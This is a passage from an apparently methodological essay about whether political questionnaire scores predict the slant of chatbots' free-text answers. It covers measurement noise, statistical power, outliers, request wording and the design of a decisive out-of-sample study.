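A relationship that really accounts for 64% of the variation would seem to account for only 19%. A study with eight models would have roughly an 18% chance of finding a statistically significant correlation, one with 26 models about a 60% chance, and one with about 39 models an 80% chance. Small studies would therefore often miss even a strong link.

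A buyer comparing commercial chatbots has only noisy scores that span a narrow range, so the low observed correlation is the one that matters for that decision, even if correcting for noise would raise it. The correction is useful for judging whether better measurements would be worth the effort, but it needs separate evidence about reliability. Without that evidence, someone could explain away any disappointing correlation by assuming that the measures were noisy enough. Model identity explains a high share of the variance in PCT scores, but this doesn't show how reliable the free-text measure is.

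A single outlier can produce a misleadingly strong correlation in a small study. If seven models show no correlation between test score and slant, adding one that is five standard deviations to the right of their average on both raises the correlation to about 0.76, but the test still can't rank the first seven. Grok could realistically be such an outlier. In the wording experiment by Sakhawat and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Fast was about six standard deviations to the right of the other models' average on the PCT's economic axis.

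### What a decisive study would need

A decisive study would give the test and a large set of ordinary requests to the same model versions, in the same weeks, with the same settings. It would need at least 40 models to have a good chance of detecting a correlation like the 0.44 in the example. More would be better, because models from the same family aren't independent, and Barmettler's 66 models came from only 27 families. Adding deliberately slanted models would widen the range, but researchers should report the results with and without them, so that a few extreme cases can't determine the answer.

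The second measure must also differ enough from a questionnaire. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) criticises earlier checks on personality and value tests because their tasks often resembled questionnaires or lacked independent evidence that they measured the intended trait. The Swiss referenda also resemble a questionnaire. A better study would take requests for information, drafts and advice from recent logs and let the models answer freely, including by giving several sides or declining.

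A study of whether test scores predict free-text answers would also have to vary how users word their requests. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues collected multiple-choice and free-text answers from the same ten models, which makes their design a useful starting point. Across both formats, switching between the two sides' preferred terms moved answers by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and switching between their assumptions moved them by 1.14 points. If the free-text requests all used neutral wording, the study might show that test scores predict the answers given to users who ask neutrally, but not whether they predict the answers given to anyone else.

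People from across the political spectrum should rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them or how it scored on the test. With several ratings per answer and several answers per issue, researchers could calculate how reliable the slant measure is. They could also check whether a model that is unusually far left on the test's tax questions is also unusually far left when it writes about taxes. They should analyze the share of one-sided answers separately, because the average slant can hide it.

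The test should then have to predict models that the researchers didn't use to work out the relationship. Its success could be measured against a simple guess that every new model has the average slant of the earlier ones:

$$\text{Skill} = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the slant of new model $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction from its test score and $\bar{y}$ is the average slant of the earlier models. A skill of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than the simple guess of $\bar{y}$, and a negative value means they are worse. The simple guess can be hard to beat. In the log replay, guessing a net liberal lean of 15 points for each of the five newer models would have been wrong by only about 4.5 points on average.

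Researchers should also test whether a questionnaire predicts better than a small sample of free text. They could ask each new model 62 ordinary political questions, to match the 62 statements in the PCT, and use the slant of those answers to predict the slant of its other free-text answers. If the sample predicted better, the main reason left to use the questionnaire would be that it is easier to score.
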